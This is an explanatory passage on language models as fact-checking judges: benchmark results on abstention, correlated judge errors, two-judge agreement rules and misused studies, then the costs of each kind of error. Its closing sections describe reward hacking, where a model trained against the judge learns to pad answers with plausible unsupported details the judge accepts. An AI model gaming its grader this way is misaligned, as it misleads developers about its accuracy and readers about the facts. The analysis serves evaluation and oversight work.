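Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. The smaller model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, calling 11 of those supported. The larger model gave one on 21, calling 7 supported. Some of these verdicts may have been justified, because a leftover passage can happen to be relevant to a claim, and others may have come from memory. But some were plainly wrong. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one Tribunal quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365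 and judged the claim refuted. The program's check didn't catch this error because the quotation was real.

Adding a judge from another company may not give an independent opinion either. Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of these they gave the same wrong verdict.

A pipeline can instead pass a claim only when two models both judge it supported. Every claim that passes this rule would also pass either judge alone, so the rule can't have a higher false support rate than either judge, or a lower over-rejection rate. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested such a rule on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, half of which were labelled "not enough evidence". They paired each of three language models with DeBERTa, a smaller classifier trained on entailment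 data, and answered "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed.

| Macro-F1 | Language model alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 0.673 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 0.599 |

The rule lowered every score, and Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that it often overturned correct answers from the language model. The design of the second judge, DeBERTa, explains part of this. DeBERTa scored only 0.316 alone and could hardly ever answer "not enough evidence". The researchers ignored its neutral probabilities, scaled support and contradiction to add up to 100%, and accepted whichever reached 52%. It could therefore abstain only when support was between 48% and 52%. They had chosen that threshold on claims that were all either supported or contradicted, so the tuning did not reward abstention. Adding a "not enough evidence" label to a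 fact-checking model achieves little if the decision rule almost never selects it.

Retrieval also limited all the judges. For 94% of the tuning claims, the five sentences passed to the judge included at least one annotated evidence sentence. For the other 6%, "not enough evidence" could be the right answer given those five sentences and still count as an error.

Claims that misuse a real study are a harder test, because the source is relevant and its content is close to the claim. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false or misleading health claims, each with the study it cited. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information", and the expected answer was always "incorrect". With the full study and a short prompt, GPT-5 gave that answer 32.5% of the time. A detailed fact-checking prompt raised this to 74.6%. Qwen3-32B reached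 77.0% when it received only the relevant passages, while Claude Opus 4.7 never exceeded 44.6%.

Some of the remaining answers were "not enough information" or missing, so GPT-5 with the detailed prompt accepted at most 25.4% of the claims. Some of the "not enough information" answers may be right under the three-label definition. If a study found that a drug worked in mice, the claim that it works in people is neutral, and an annotator who calls the claim incorrect is judging the misuse of the study. Claude Opus 4.7 with the detailed prompt gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, so repeating the question wouldn't have helped.

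### Which error costs more

When a judge screens claims for human review, false support usually does more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but nobody sees a bad claim that the judge passes. In the example with 1,000 claims, reviewers read 105 claims to find 60 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 90 bad claims but also flags 180 good ones. Reviewers would then read 165 more claims to find another 30 bad ones. The extra reading is clearly worthwhile for claims about drug doses, but perhaps not for claims in film reviews. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the passed claims to check whether the judge is missing bad ones. At the original threshold, 4.5% of passed claims are unsupported, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one.

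False support does even more harm when approval is automatic, because no person checks the approved claims before they reach readers. Suppose a publisher wanted at most 1% of approved claims to be unsupported. If 10% of all claims were still bad and the judge still rejected 5% of the good ones, its false support rate would have to fall from 40% to below 9%. The publisher would need to show that the judge achieves this on the publisher's own kind of text, including additions that are true but not in the source. If the system deletes whatever the judge rejects, one of the 45 good claims lost could be a warning about a medicine, so it is safer to send rejected claims to a person or replace them with the source's own words.

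A tester who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the estimated error rate for both. When unsupported claims are rare, misjudging the over-rejection rate distorts the estimate more than misjudging the false support rate. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the over-rejection rate moves the corrected estimate by about 1.6 points, while the same error in the false support rate moves it by about 0.2. Anyone comparing two systems should measure the judge's error rates separately on each system's output. Otherwise, a system that adds unsupported but true details will look better than one that adds false details just as often, because judges tend to miss unsupported details that are true.

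Training has a different problem, because the model being trained can adapt to the judge. Suppose a model earns one point for each claim the judge accepts, loses one for each it rejects, and gets nothing for leaving a claim out. With a false support rate of 40%, an unsupported claim loses 0.2 points on average, but that rate covers many kinds of claim. If the judge accepts 80% of plausible unsupported details such as "medical" or "physics", each one earns 0.6 points on average, and training will favour answers full of them. The judge's false support rate on the model's output would then rise, even though the judge hadn't changed.

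False support is therefore the more harmful error in training as well, and a heavier penalty for rejected claims only partly fixes the problem. With a penalty of four points, adding a claim raises the model's average score only if the judge accepts it more than 80% of the time, so the plausible details would no longer raise the score. But a supported claim that takes several steps to verify would now lose half a point on average if the judge accepted it only 70% of the time. The model would learn to leave such claims out and stay close to the source's wording. Developers who train against a judge need people to label fresh samples of the model's output throughout training, because error rates measured at the start describe claims that the model may no longer be writing.
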